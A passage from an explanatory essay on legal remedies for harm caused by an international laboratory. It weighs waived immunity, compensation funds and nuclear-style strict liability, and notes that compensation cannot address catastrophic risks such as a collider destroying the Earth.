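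Finally, victims need a way to claim compensation. The countries that set up the laboratory could waive its immunity for harm to outsiders or create a compensation fund. International conventions on nuclear accidents make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault and require it to have insurance. A similar rule would spare the hospital from having to prove which of the many people involved was to blame. Governments would have to decide how much of each payment came from the laboratory's own budget. Staff would have less reason to be careful if taxpayers covered everything, but a laboratory that paid a large share might have to cut its testing.

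Compensation can't help with the worst harms. Johnson notes that a suit against CERN for damages would be legally possible after its collider had destroyed the Earth, but impossible in practice. The only useful safeguard against a risk of that size is someone with the power to block the project beforehand.
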